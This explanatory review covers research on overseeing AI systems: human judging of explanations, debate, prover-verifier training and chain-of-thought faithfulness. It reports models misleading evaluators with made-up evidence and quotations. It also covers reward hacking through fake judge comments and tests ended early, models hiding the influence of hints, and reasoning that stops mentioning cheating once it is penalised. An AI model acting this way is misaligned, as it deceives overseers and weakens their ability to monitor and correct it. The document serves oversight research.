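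People accepted the fewest wrong answers when given the two-sided explanation, so Palod and colleagues recommend it. They compare it to asking a reviewer for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. But each percentage for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements, so the difference between 54% and 47% could easily be chance. The experiment is much stronger evidence that people find this task hard than that any one format solves it.

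Participants also said how well they knew each problem. Among those who said they could not solve it, 47% of judgements were correct when they saw only the answer, 57% when they saw arguments on both sides and 59% when they saw the full reasoning. Those who said they knew the answer immediately were correct 80% of the time when they saw only the answer. This group was small, but the result is what Fok and Weld would expect, because people who can check an answer themselves have little need for an explanation.

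### How much a good rating is worth

After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI system reached its answer. They found the one-sided argument most helpful and the full reasoning least helpful, even though a different model had written the one-sided argument afterwards, with no access to how the first model worked.

The percentages that Palod and colleagues published also make it possible to work out how often an answer was right when people rated its explanation as helpful, and how often it was right when they did not:

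| Explanation | People rated it helpful | Answers that were right when they did | Answers that were right when they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for the answer | 83% | 51% | 47% |
| Arguments for and against | 72% | 53% | 43% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64% | 52% | 47% |
| Full reasoning | 57% | 55% | 44% |

A favourable rating of the reasoning was almost no guide to whether an answer was correct, but people relied on it. They accepted 87% of the answers whose full reasoning they found helpful, and 44% of those accepted answers were wrong, compared with half of all answers. When they did not find the reasoning helpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers, and their judgements were more accurate.

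The rating question was about how the system had reached its answer, so participants were not directly rating whether the explanation was true. Developers who collect ratings of explanations may have the same problem, because a person can honestly report that an explanation was helpful without having learned anything about whether to believe it.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, would go further and discourage people from asking models for their reasons at all. They argue for this but don't test it in an experiment. They think phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" encourage people to see a model as something that thinks. This makes it possible for people to defer to the model, and they do so if they also believe it knows more than they do.

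Lack and colleagues cite research in which an explanation increased trust even though its content was random. They also report that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click on a link to check it. The low click rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because many people may not care enough about the answer to check it. In the exam experiment, people accepted no more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning than when they saw no explanation. Lack and colleagues' argument is stronger for the short summaries that many products show in place of the full reasoning, because a reader cannot find a faulty step that the summary leaves out.

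### Training a model to win approval

If people approve of wrong answers that sound right, training a model on their approval could teach it to produce more such answers. Many developers train models this way, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate those judgements, and then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

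*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how training a model on human feedback affects people's ability to judge its answers. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In the other task, ten university students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own examples.

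The training barely changed how often the models were right. But people approved of their answers more often, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, and accepted many more of the wrong ones:

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Arguments like those that earlier judges believed | 41% | 65% |
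| Questions about a passage | Answers like those that chatbot users preferred | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 30% | 48% |

Before training, the models often made up irrelevant evidence, or started arguing for one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, their false arguments were more consistent. In one case, a model made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator agreed with the answer because of the figures. The wrong programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on running their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of them. The students spent slightly longer on the programs after the models' training, so their extra mistakes were not due to laziness.

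Other researchers cited this as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. In the reading task, the program cut the passages so short during training that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions. The reward model did not receive the passage at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

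Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three set-ups, the one based on chatbot users' preferences. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before it answered. The new model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had not improved accuracy. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the newer model or the added reasoning must account for part of the difference.

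Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the models in the other two set-ups. The original evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, but the criticism undermines the claim that a normal training process would produce models like these. They still think that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but they question how often that happens in practice and how large the effect is.

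The flawed set-up also resembles the overseer's problem in one way, because a reward model that never sees the passage is like a doctor who cannot tell whether the medical claims in an explanation are true. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues defended the limited information on similar grounds, saying that people with little time do not check everything either. But the model in training was also missing most of the passage, so it usually could not have given an answer it knew to be right. Neither version of the experiment tested a model that knows the right answer but can win more approval with a different one, as might happen with a superhuman system.

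### Training a model to be checkable

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an attempt at OpenAI to make a model's solutions to maths problems for schoolchildren easier to check. The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family and first rewarded a model only for reaching the right answer. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made more mistakes and took longer than they had with solutions from before the model's training.

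The researchers then brought in a much smaller model as a verifier and repeated these steps:

1. They trained the verifier to predict which solutions were correct, using problems with known answers.
2. They trained the larger model, the prover, to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. In the sneaky role, it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier found convincing.
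3. They added the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the verifier's training examples and started again.

Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. People also judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, they judged them as well as they had judged the model's solutions before the training, even though the model had become considerably better at the problems. These people had played no part in the training, so making solutions easier for a small model to check had also made them easier for people to check.

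Both this experiment and the one by Wen and colleagues trained a model to convince a weaker judge. But in the school-maths experiment, a convincing solution earned the helpful prover a reward only if it was also correct, and the verifier kept learning from solutions designed to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, and the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on the prover's solutions generally delayed this decline, but there was no clear sign that the solutions became easier for people to judge.

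The sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge as training continued. Early ones contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single slip, such as turning a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. The researchers warn that this part of the human study had design flaws. If the result is right, the method also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes. That could help train people or other models to find them, but it would be dangerous if someone used the sneaky role to give advice.

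Making solutions checkable also reduced accuracy. The resulting model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only to be correct. The researchers call this difference a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoided it by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, called a translator, rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it. On a similar set of problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. A version of the original method was right 22.3% of the time.

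Kim and Lee used small, older models and did not test the translated solutions on people. Their results show that accuracy need not fall, but they do not yet show that the translations help anyone judge an answer. For a superhuman system, the translator would also need to find an argument that the overseer could check, and there might not be a short one.

The method worked when the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, the later training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work at all, although different settings might have helped. The later training also required questions with known answers. Developers could hope that a system trained this way would remain just as checkable on questions that nobody can answer, but neither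 group tested this.

### Asking what a learner can do afterwards

Another way to judge an explanation is to test whether people can do something new after receiving it. This is different from asking what they think of it, because a student can praise a lesson without learning enough to solve the next problem.

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess without studying human games and plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that it used and people did not, then tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn them.

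They began with the patterns of activity inside AlphaZero's neural network. Before it moves, the program considers many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation that it chose with worse ones and looked for a pattern that consistently separated them. They treated each such pattern as a possible concept. Most of these might have been meaningless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters:

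- **Is it teachable?** They showed another AI model examples of the concept and checked whether this helped it choose better moves in similar positions.
- **Is it new?** They checked whether the concept contained information that was present in AlphaZero's games but missing from games between humans.

For each concept that passed, the researchers found chess positions in which the best plan depended on it. The grandmasters first tried to find the right moves in some of these positions, then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and finally tried to solve new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its examples.

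In one position, most strong players would attack the enemy king, because White's queen and rooks are already aimed at it. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This seems to abandon the attack and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers say this concept is hard to name without oversimplifying it.

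The grandmasters learned from well-chosen examples of AlphaZero's play, without any explanation in words. Under a literal reading of the explanation standard, this would not count in the program's favor, even though some of the best players in the world learned something new from it.

Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary. It had only four players, so their improvement could partly reflect practice or easier positions in the second test. The test scored players on how often they agreed with AlphaZero, which is a good measure only because people have other evidence that AlphaZero plays well. Someone learning from a bad teacher could improve on the same kind of test by copying the teacher's mistakes.

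### Predicting the system's other answers

A simulatability test measures whether an explanation helps a person predict what the system will do in other cases. Suppose a system recommends less fluid for a patient with sepsis and explains that the patient's heart is weak. A doctor who believes this explanation will expect the system to recommend more fluid for an otherwise identical patient with a healthy heart. Researchers can change that detail, run the system again and compare its answer with the doctor's prediction.

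One correct prediction proves little, because the doctor might have made it without the explanation. Researchers therefore compare people who have read the explanations with people who have not. If doctors who haven't read them correctly predict 60 of 100 new recommendations, and doctors who have read them predict 80, the second group has learned something about the system from the explanations. The new cases have to differ from those in the explanations, or people could succeed by repeating answers they had already seen.

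In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used tests of this kind to compare five ways of explaining a model's predictions. Few of the methods clearly helped people predict what the model would do, and participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help. The study used simpler models than today's, but the result matches the exam experiment, in which people's ratings were a poor guide to which answers were right.

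An important practical advantage of simulatability is that overseers can test it without knowing the best dose. The doctor predicts what the system will recommend, and the researchers check her prediction by running the system. The test therefore does not show whether the recommendation is right. An explanation might teach a doctor to predict perfectly that a system will give too much fluid to every patient with kidney disease. That would be very useful if she knew it was too much, but otherwise she would predict the mistake without recognising it.

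A doctor who could predict all of a superhuman system's recommendations would no longer need the system. Realistically, an explanation can at most help her predict some of them, such as how the dose will change if the patient's blood pressure falls. She would still have to trust the system when her predictions fail, and some of those recommendations may be based on something she does not know.

A hospital would need to measure the outcomes of doctors' later patients to find out whether a system had taught the doctors to choose better doses or only to choose the same doses as the system. It would also need doctors who could learn what the system had to teach. Schut and colleagues chose world champions partly because AlphaZero's concepts might be just within their reach. If the champions had learned nothing, their scores alone would not have shown whether the concepts were worthless or only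 too hard to learn.

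## What experiments with debate have found

In the exam experiment, people who read arguments for and against an answer were only slightly better than chance at judging it. In a debate, each side can also reply to the other. Researchers usually test whether this helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single system tries to convince the same judge of one answer. They use questions whose answers they already know and count how often the judge is right.

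### Stories that the judge has not read

The early experiments used questions about short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The debaters had read the story and could show the judge certified quotations from it, but the judge could not see the rest. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explains that the judge stands in for a non-expert and someone who has read the story for an expert. Each question had two possible answers, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

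*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people, compared with 74% after consultancy, in which one person argued for an answer. When AI systems did the arguing, judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. Judges thought the AI debaters engaged poorly with each other's arguments. The AI consultants were also bad at defending wrong answers, so judges needed an opponent less to expose them. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models did help weaker judges in this kind of experiment.

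*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) provides another reason to include an opponent. Before any special training, a GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant had only a 50% chance of being right.

A judge who isn't shown the story can read as well as anyone and lacks only the text, so a single genuine quotation may settle the question. This differs from the position of a doctor who already has the patient's whole chart, because quoting the chart can't supply what the doctor is missing.

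Debate has helped less when the judge could see all the material. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues that covered mathematics, coding and logic and found smaller gains over consultancy. The 2026 paper also notes that debate's advantage on the story questions weakened when judges could read the story. So some of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge reason about it.

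### A critic for code and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. In their version, a model acting as proposer answers a question. The same model, acting as critic, then says whether it agrees with the answer and why. After two rounds of argument, a weaker model judges whether the answer is right.

In many earlier experiments, researchers assigned the consultant an answer to defend, and it was wrong half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%, which is a low standard for debate to beat. In this experiment, the consultant defended its own answer, as a real system would.

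The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The researchers scored judges out of 100 using macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. A judge who approves everything scores poorly, even if most of the answers are right.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the judge solved alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
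|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | 14.0 points (7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

Where debate helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong answers, which is the error an overseer most needs to reduce, fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The judges rejected about as many right answers as before.

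Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if two conditions hold:

1. The critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer.
2. The judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

Both conditions held in the three pairings that improved and failed in the two that did not, where the critics were no better than their judges. The gpt-oss judge also did less checking when it had a critic. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic and 16% to 31% of those reached with one.

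This is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. The two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment cannot show whether one matters more. The first condition is also hard to confirm where it matters most. Testers can run programs to measure whether a critic is better than a judge on programming tasks, but they have no such measure for doses that nobody can score.

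The rounds of argument after the critic's first statement made almost no difference. In the pairings that improved, judges who saw only the answer and the first criticism gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who saw the full debate. A hospital checking a recommended dose might get most of the benefit of a debate from a single independent criticism, provided its doctors could verify what the critic pointed out.

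### When more explanation makes the judge worse

In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added competition mathematics for three of their pairings. The results allow a comparison between a judge who sees only a solution and one who also reads the proposer's defence of it:

| Debaters and judge | Solution only | Solution and defence | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
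| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

All three judges scored lower after reading the defence. The researchers read transcripts and found that a one-sided defence led the less capable judges to agree with false solutions much more often. For gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by more than six points but was no better than giving the judge only the solution, so the critic only made up for the harm the defence had done. On the logic puzzles, however, the Gemini judge did better with a defence than without one, and better still with a critic.

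Elasky and colleagues also found that, for the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (a measure of how many cases it identified correctly) fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of the drop may come from harder questions, which are more likely to mislead both critic and judge. But the researchers suspect that the judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's view.

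That is hard to reconcile with their second condition, because the same Qwen judge had seemed to check nearly everything. The explanation may be that the researchers measured checking only in verdicts that were correct. A judge could check carefully in those cases and still accept a bad criticism in others.

A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 might favour debate simply because consultancy makes judges say yes more often. The researchers replied with ordinary accuracy figures, which rose by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points in the three pairings that had improved on code and logic. The commenter also objected that the debate was not really adversarial, since the critic was free to agree with the proposer. The researchers accept this. Their results show that an honest second opinion can help a weaker judge, but the experiment did not include any attempt to deceive the judge.

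### People who begin with a view

Real judges often have opinions before they hear any arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged factual claims about the disease, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. They then read arguments by GPT-4o, questioned it and judged the claims again.

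Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. The sceptics improved by seven percentage points after debates and five after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of debate's advantage came from people with mainstream views, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancy sessions.

In 140 of the consultancy sessions, the participant was right at first and the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Only 49% of these participants were still right at the end. This result shows how easily a fluent system could mislead people if it were mistaken or had other aims, but not how often a real system would, because the researchers had told the model to argue for false claims. Knowing something about the subject did little to protect participants, since those with mainstream views gave up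 right answers more often than sceptics did.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used less familiar subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). Its five experiments with people produced 507 final judgments. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each participant read one debate or questioned one consultant.

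In the main experiment, 92 people judged a claim before and after reading a debate about it. The number who judged correctly rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%). Among people who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a meaningful change, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Confidence rose less after debates, from 58 to 68.

The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. Tossing a coin would give a judge a 50% chance of being right, which is better than the 41.3% of judges who were right before the debates. That figure was so low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to hold a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had developed a reliable supersonic aircraft. Judges with a false belief were right 44% of the time after the debates, up from 20%. If all 92 judges had tossed coins, there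 would have been about a 9% chance that at least 53 would be right.

The way people changed their minds provides better evidence. Of the 23 people who switched answers, 19 went from wrong to right and 4 went from right to wrong. If they had switched at random, about 14 would have moved to the right answer, because more people were wrong to begin with. So the debates seem to have given people some guidance, though many still chose the wrong answer.

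In another experiment, 89 people read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same general topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the first claim before the debate. The researchers suggest that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions, but the result was not significantly better than guessing (*p* = 1.0 after they corrected for the number of tests). This is not good evidence that a debate about one patient's dose would help a doctor with the next patient.

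### Combining several judges

The strongest human result came from combining judgments. The researchers formed 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate, and gave more weight to more confident votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Groups deciding by coin toss would score that high less than 1% of the time.

More confident judges were more often right. Judges who had read a debate about the claim itself were right 61% of the time, but the quarter or so who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time. The researchers combined the judges' answers afterwards, so the groups never met. When other participants discussed a debate together, the discussion did not make them more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before it and 62.2% afterwards.

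Voting among judges, like consulting independent sources, helps by cancelling out mistakes that are not shared. The debaters in this experiment were not searching for an argument that would mislead all the judges.

AI judges gave mixed results. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be chance, and a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so the experiment mainly tested whether a debate could talk them out of the truth rather than whether it could inform a judge who didn't know the facts.

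The researchers also told some models to start from a true or false belief about the topic. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Outnumbered judges tended to switch to the majority's answer, and they switched more often when they had been right than when they had been wrong. On panels of different models, they switched more often when they had been wrong. A hospital that used several copies of one model as a jury could therefore get less reliable verdicts by requiring a consensus than by counting their separate votes.

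### What happens when the debaters practise

In all the recent experiments, the debaters were ordinary models following instructions. The original proposal was to train them to win, which would give them thousands of chances to find out what fools the judge.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports the most encouraging test of this. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model called Alice on competition mathematics, using the verdicts of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. The judge did not learn during training. Without an opponent, Alice soon learned to exploit mistakes in the scoring instead of doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. One trick was to insert comments into a solution as though the judge or a critic had written them. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of Alice's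 solutions contained such comments.

The researchers then added a critic, Bob, who earned more whenever Alice earned less. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. More importantly, with Bob her accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because on questions with no known answers, developers could not see when accuracy had begun to fall, so they could not stop the training at the right moment.

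Training did not make Bob honest. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended on the judge rejecting them, and late in training he rarely conceded. Some of his criticisms identified real gaps, while others were quibbles about the wording of the question. In early runs with no limit on length, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time because their length swayed the judge. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle mistake.

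When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's work. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and Alice more accurate. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies, but their critics had not been trained to win, and replies may help more when the critic has learned to bluff.

The researchers also trained Bob separately with the true answers available. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge which were right. They also tried to help the judge by making Alice set out her solution in short numbered steps, but this made her less accurate and did not prevent reward hacking.

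The DeepMind paper compares its results with a similar 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, who trained Qwen models to debate easier mathematics problems. Their proposer also became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, so reward hacking got worse. The DeepMind researchers think the results differed partly because the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems. Wells and colleagues had limited how much it could reason, perhaps to leave room for improvement.

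Together, the two studies show that debate can produce better answers even as the judge's verdicts become less reliable. That might satisfy a developer who only wants to train a better model, but it would not help a doctor who has one recommended dose and a single debate about it, because she has to rely on the verdict.

### Judges who could not do the task

The Gemini judge in the logic experiment is the clearest case of a judge that could not do the task itself. It solved only one puzzle in eight, but when judging a stronger model's answers it scored 72 out of 100 after seeing only the answer and 91 after a debate. Someone who could never have thought of a rule can still test it against the example grids, much as a person can check a finished sudoku. The critic helped by pointing to a grid that did not fit the rule.

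People judging claims about mirror life had nothing like this to test. They could notice a contradiction or a question that one debater avoided, but they mostly had to decide which account sounded more plausible. Individual judges were right 58% of the time. The comparison is rough because the judges, tasks and scores all differ, but it suggests that being unable to find an answer matters much less than being unable to check the point that decides the debate.

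A larger gap in ability makes oversight harder. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had stronger and weaker language models play four games that resemble oversight. They rated each model's general ability using scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. A gap of 400 points means that the higher-rated model should win about 91% of such votes. From the results, they estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it, even if it could first use models of intermediate ability as overseers:

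| Game | Overseer's estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden killer in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is barely better than a coin toss, since a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time. Random players almost never win the other games, so debate's higher estimate does not show that it is far safer. Engels and colleagues found that more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Their estimates extend trends from a limited set of models and simple games, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

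No experiment has tested debate with a system far beyond every human. Most experiments use a design called sandwiching, in which a non-expert works with an AI system and the researchers compare the result with an expert's answer. If an expert can supply the right answer, the system is not beyond all experts on that question. The mirror-life researchers acknowledge that no current set-up fully reproduces the situation that concerns them. The DeepMind researchers add that their judge and debaters were similar kinds of model, and that a gap between people and a superhuman system might cause different kinds of failure.

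The debaters in these experiments also had little opportunity to use the most worrying tactic from the theory, which is to make a long argument with a mistake that nobody can find. In a debate about a supersonic airliner, for example, each side wrote only 100 words at a time.

Machine-checked proofs could allow a harder test. Researchers could take a statement that no mathematician knew how to settle, but that an AI system had settled with a proof checked by a proof assistant. Two systems would debate whether the statement was true, and the judges would not know the result. This would measure how well people can judge a debate on a question that no human expert could have answered.

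## Whether the explanation gives the system's own reasons

In the debate experiments, researchers counted how often a judge accepted the right answer. But a hospital that has accepted one good dose also has to decide how much to rely on the system for the next patient. A sound argument for the first dose helps with that decision only if it reflects how the system chose the dose.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

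Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing a faithful explanation with a plausible one, which people find convincing. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. Suppose the explanation cites the defendant's five earlier offences, but the model relied on his postcode. A strange explanation would have made the judge suspicious, but the judge would probably accept this one and never ask whether a postcode is a fair reason to keep someone in prison.

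Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by reading an explanation, however carefully, whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need an explanation. They also advise against scoring explanations by comparing them with ones people have written. When a model gets something wrong, a faithful explanation should contain its bad reasoning, which no expert would have written down.

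An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the parts of a text it supposedly relied on. When its answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when its answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would make better decisions with the highlights, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. They would help an overseer tell whether a particular answer was right, but not why the model fails or whether it will fail on a new kind of text.

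### Planting a hint

Researchers test faithfulness by changing something and checking whether the explanation changes with it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses that a test must be able to prove an explanation wrong. It cites work by Adebayo and colleagues on methods that produce the same explanation even after researchers replace a model's learned numbers with random ones, which means the explanation cannot depend on anything the model learned.

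For a model that explains itself in words, a common test is to plant a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of its explanations in those cases mention the hint.

Some switches happen by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on another attempt. Suppose a model switches to C on 45 of 100 questions with the hint, and on 5 of 100 when the researchers ask again without it. The hint probably caused about 40 of the 45 switches. If ten explanations mention the hint, the model reported its influence about 25% of the time.

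Like a simulatability test, this test requires no knowledge of the subject. A hospital could add a note to a patient's file saying that a senior colleague prefers a higher dose. If the system then raises the dose but cites only the patient's blood pressure, its explanation has left out something that affected its decision. Following the colleague's advice might have been sensible, but the doctor reading the explanation would think the system had reached the same view independently.

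In one 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues showed models a series of solved problems in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and did not mention the pattern.

Developers later trained "reasoning models" to write out their working at length before answering. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that these models mentioned planted cues more often than ordinary models, which rarely did, although results varied widely between types of cue. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. When Claude changed its answer to match a hint, its written reasoning mentioned using the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

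Two papers from March 2026 returned to DeepSeek R1. *Lie to Me* (2026) again put hints in the questions, while *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" in the model's reasoning, as though the model had written them. R1 had originally given the answers in question 99.7% of the time, but this fell to 43.6% after plausible thoughts against them and 26.4% after extreme ones. The researchers then checked whether R1 mentioned the planted thought when it explained its answer.

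| Where researchers put the hint | How often DeepSeek R1 mentioned it |
|---|---|
| In the question (Anthropic) | 39% |
| In the question (*Lie to Me*) | 74.8% |
| In its reasoning, as a plausible thought | 35.3% |
| In its reasoning, as an extreme thought | 5.1% |

The gap between the top two rows shows how much the result depends on the test. *Lie to Me* suggests three causes: its hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier study, and the paper counted more kinds of statement as a mention of the hint. So neither figure is a general measure of how faithful R1 is. Even at the higher figure, R1 left out the hint in about a quarter of the cases where the hint had changed its answer.

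The planted thoughts also changed the answers, which shows that written reasoning affects what a model concludes and is worth reading. But when a model explains its answer afterwards, it can leave out a reason that appears in its written working. A doctor who asks a system to justify a dose it has already recommended gets this second, less reliable kind of explanation.

Hint tests cover only the influences that someone thought to plant. A model's explanations might always mention a professor's opinion but never the order of the options. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect anyone to find a perfectly faithful explanation, because every explanation simplifies the model's reasoning and so departs from it in some cases. They would rather measure whether explanations are faithful enough for a particular task or type of case. For example, a hospital might find that a system's explanations reliably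 report the effect of blood tests but not of colleagues' opinions. Newer models also increasingly solve hard problems without written reasoning, which leaves overseers less to examine.

### When training changes what a model writes

Incomplete reasoning can still be very informative. Naru News describes 2025 research by OpenAI on a model that sometimes cheated by ending a program's tests early so that the program seemed to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. In a related experiment, the researchers penalised a model during training when its reasoning revealed cheating. The model then cheated less but did not stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned the cheating.

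Google produced a similar result by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which developers unintentionally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were forms of reward hacking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. Over the course of the training:

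- Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The problem had probably grown, but anyone judging the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it had shrunk by more than half. If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, the 26% increase would mean 1,260 on the same amount of work at the end. The number it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459.

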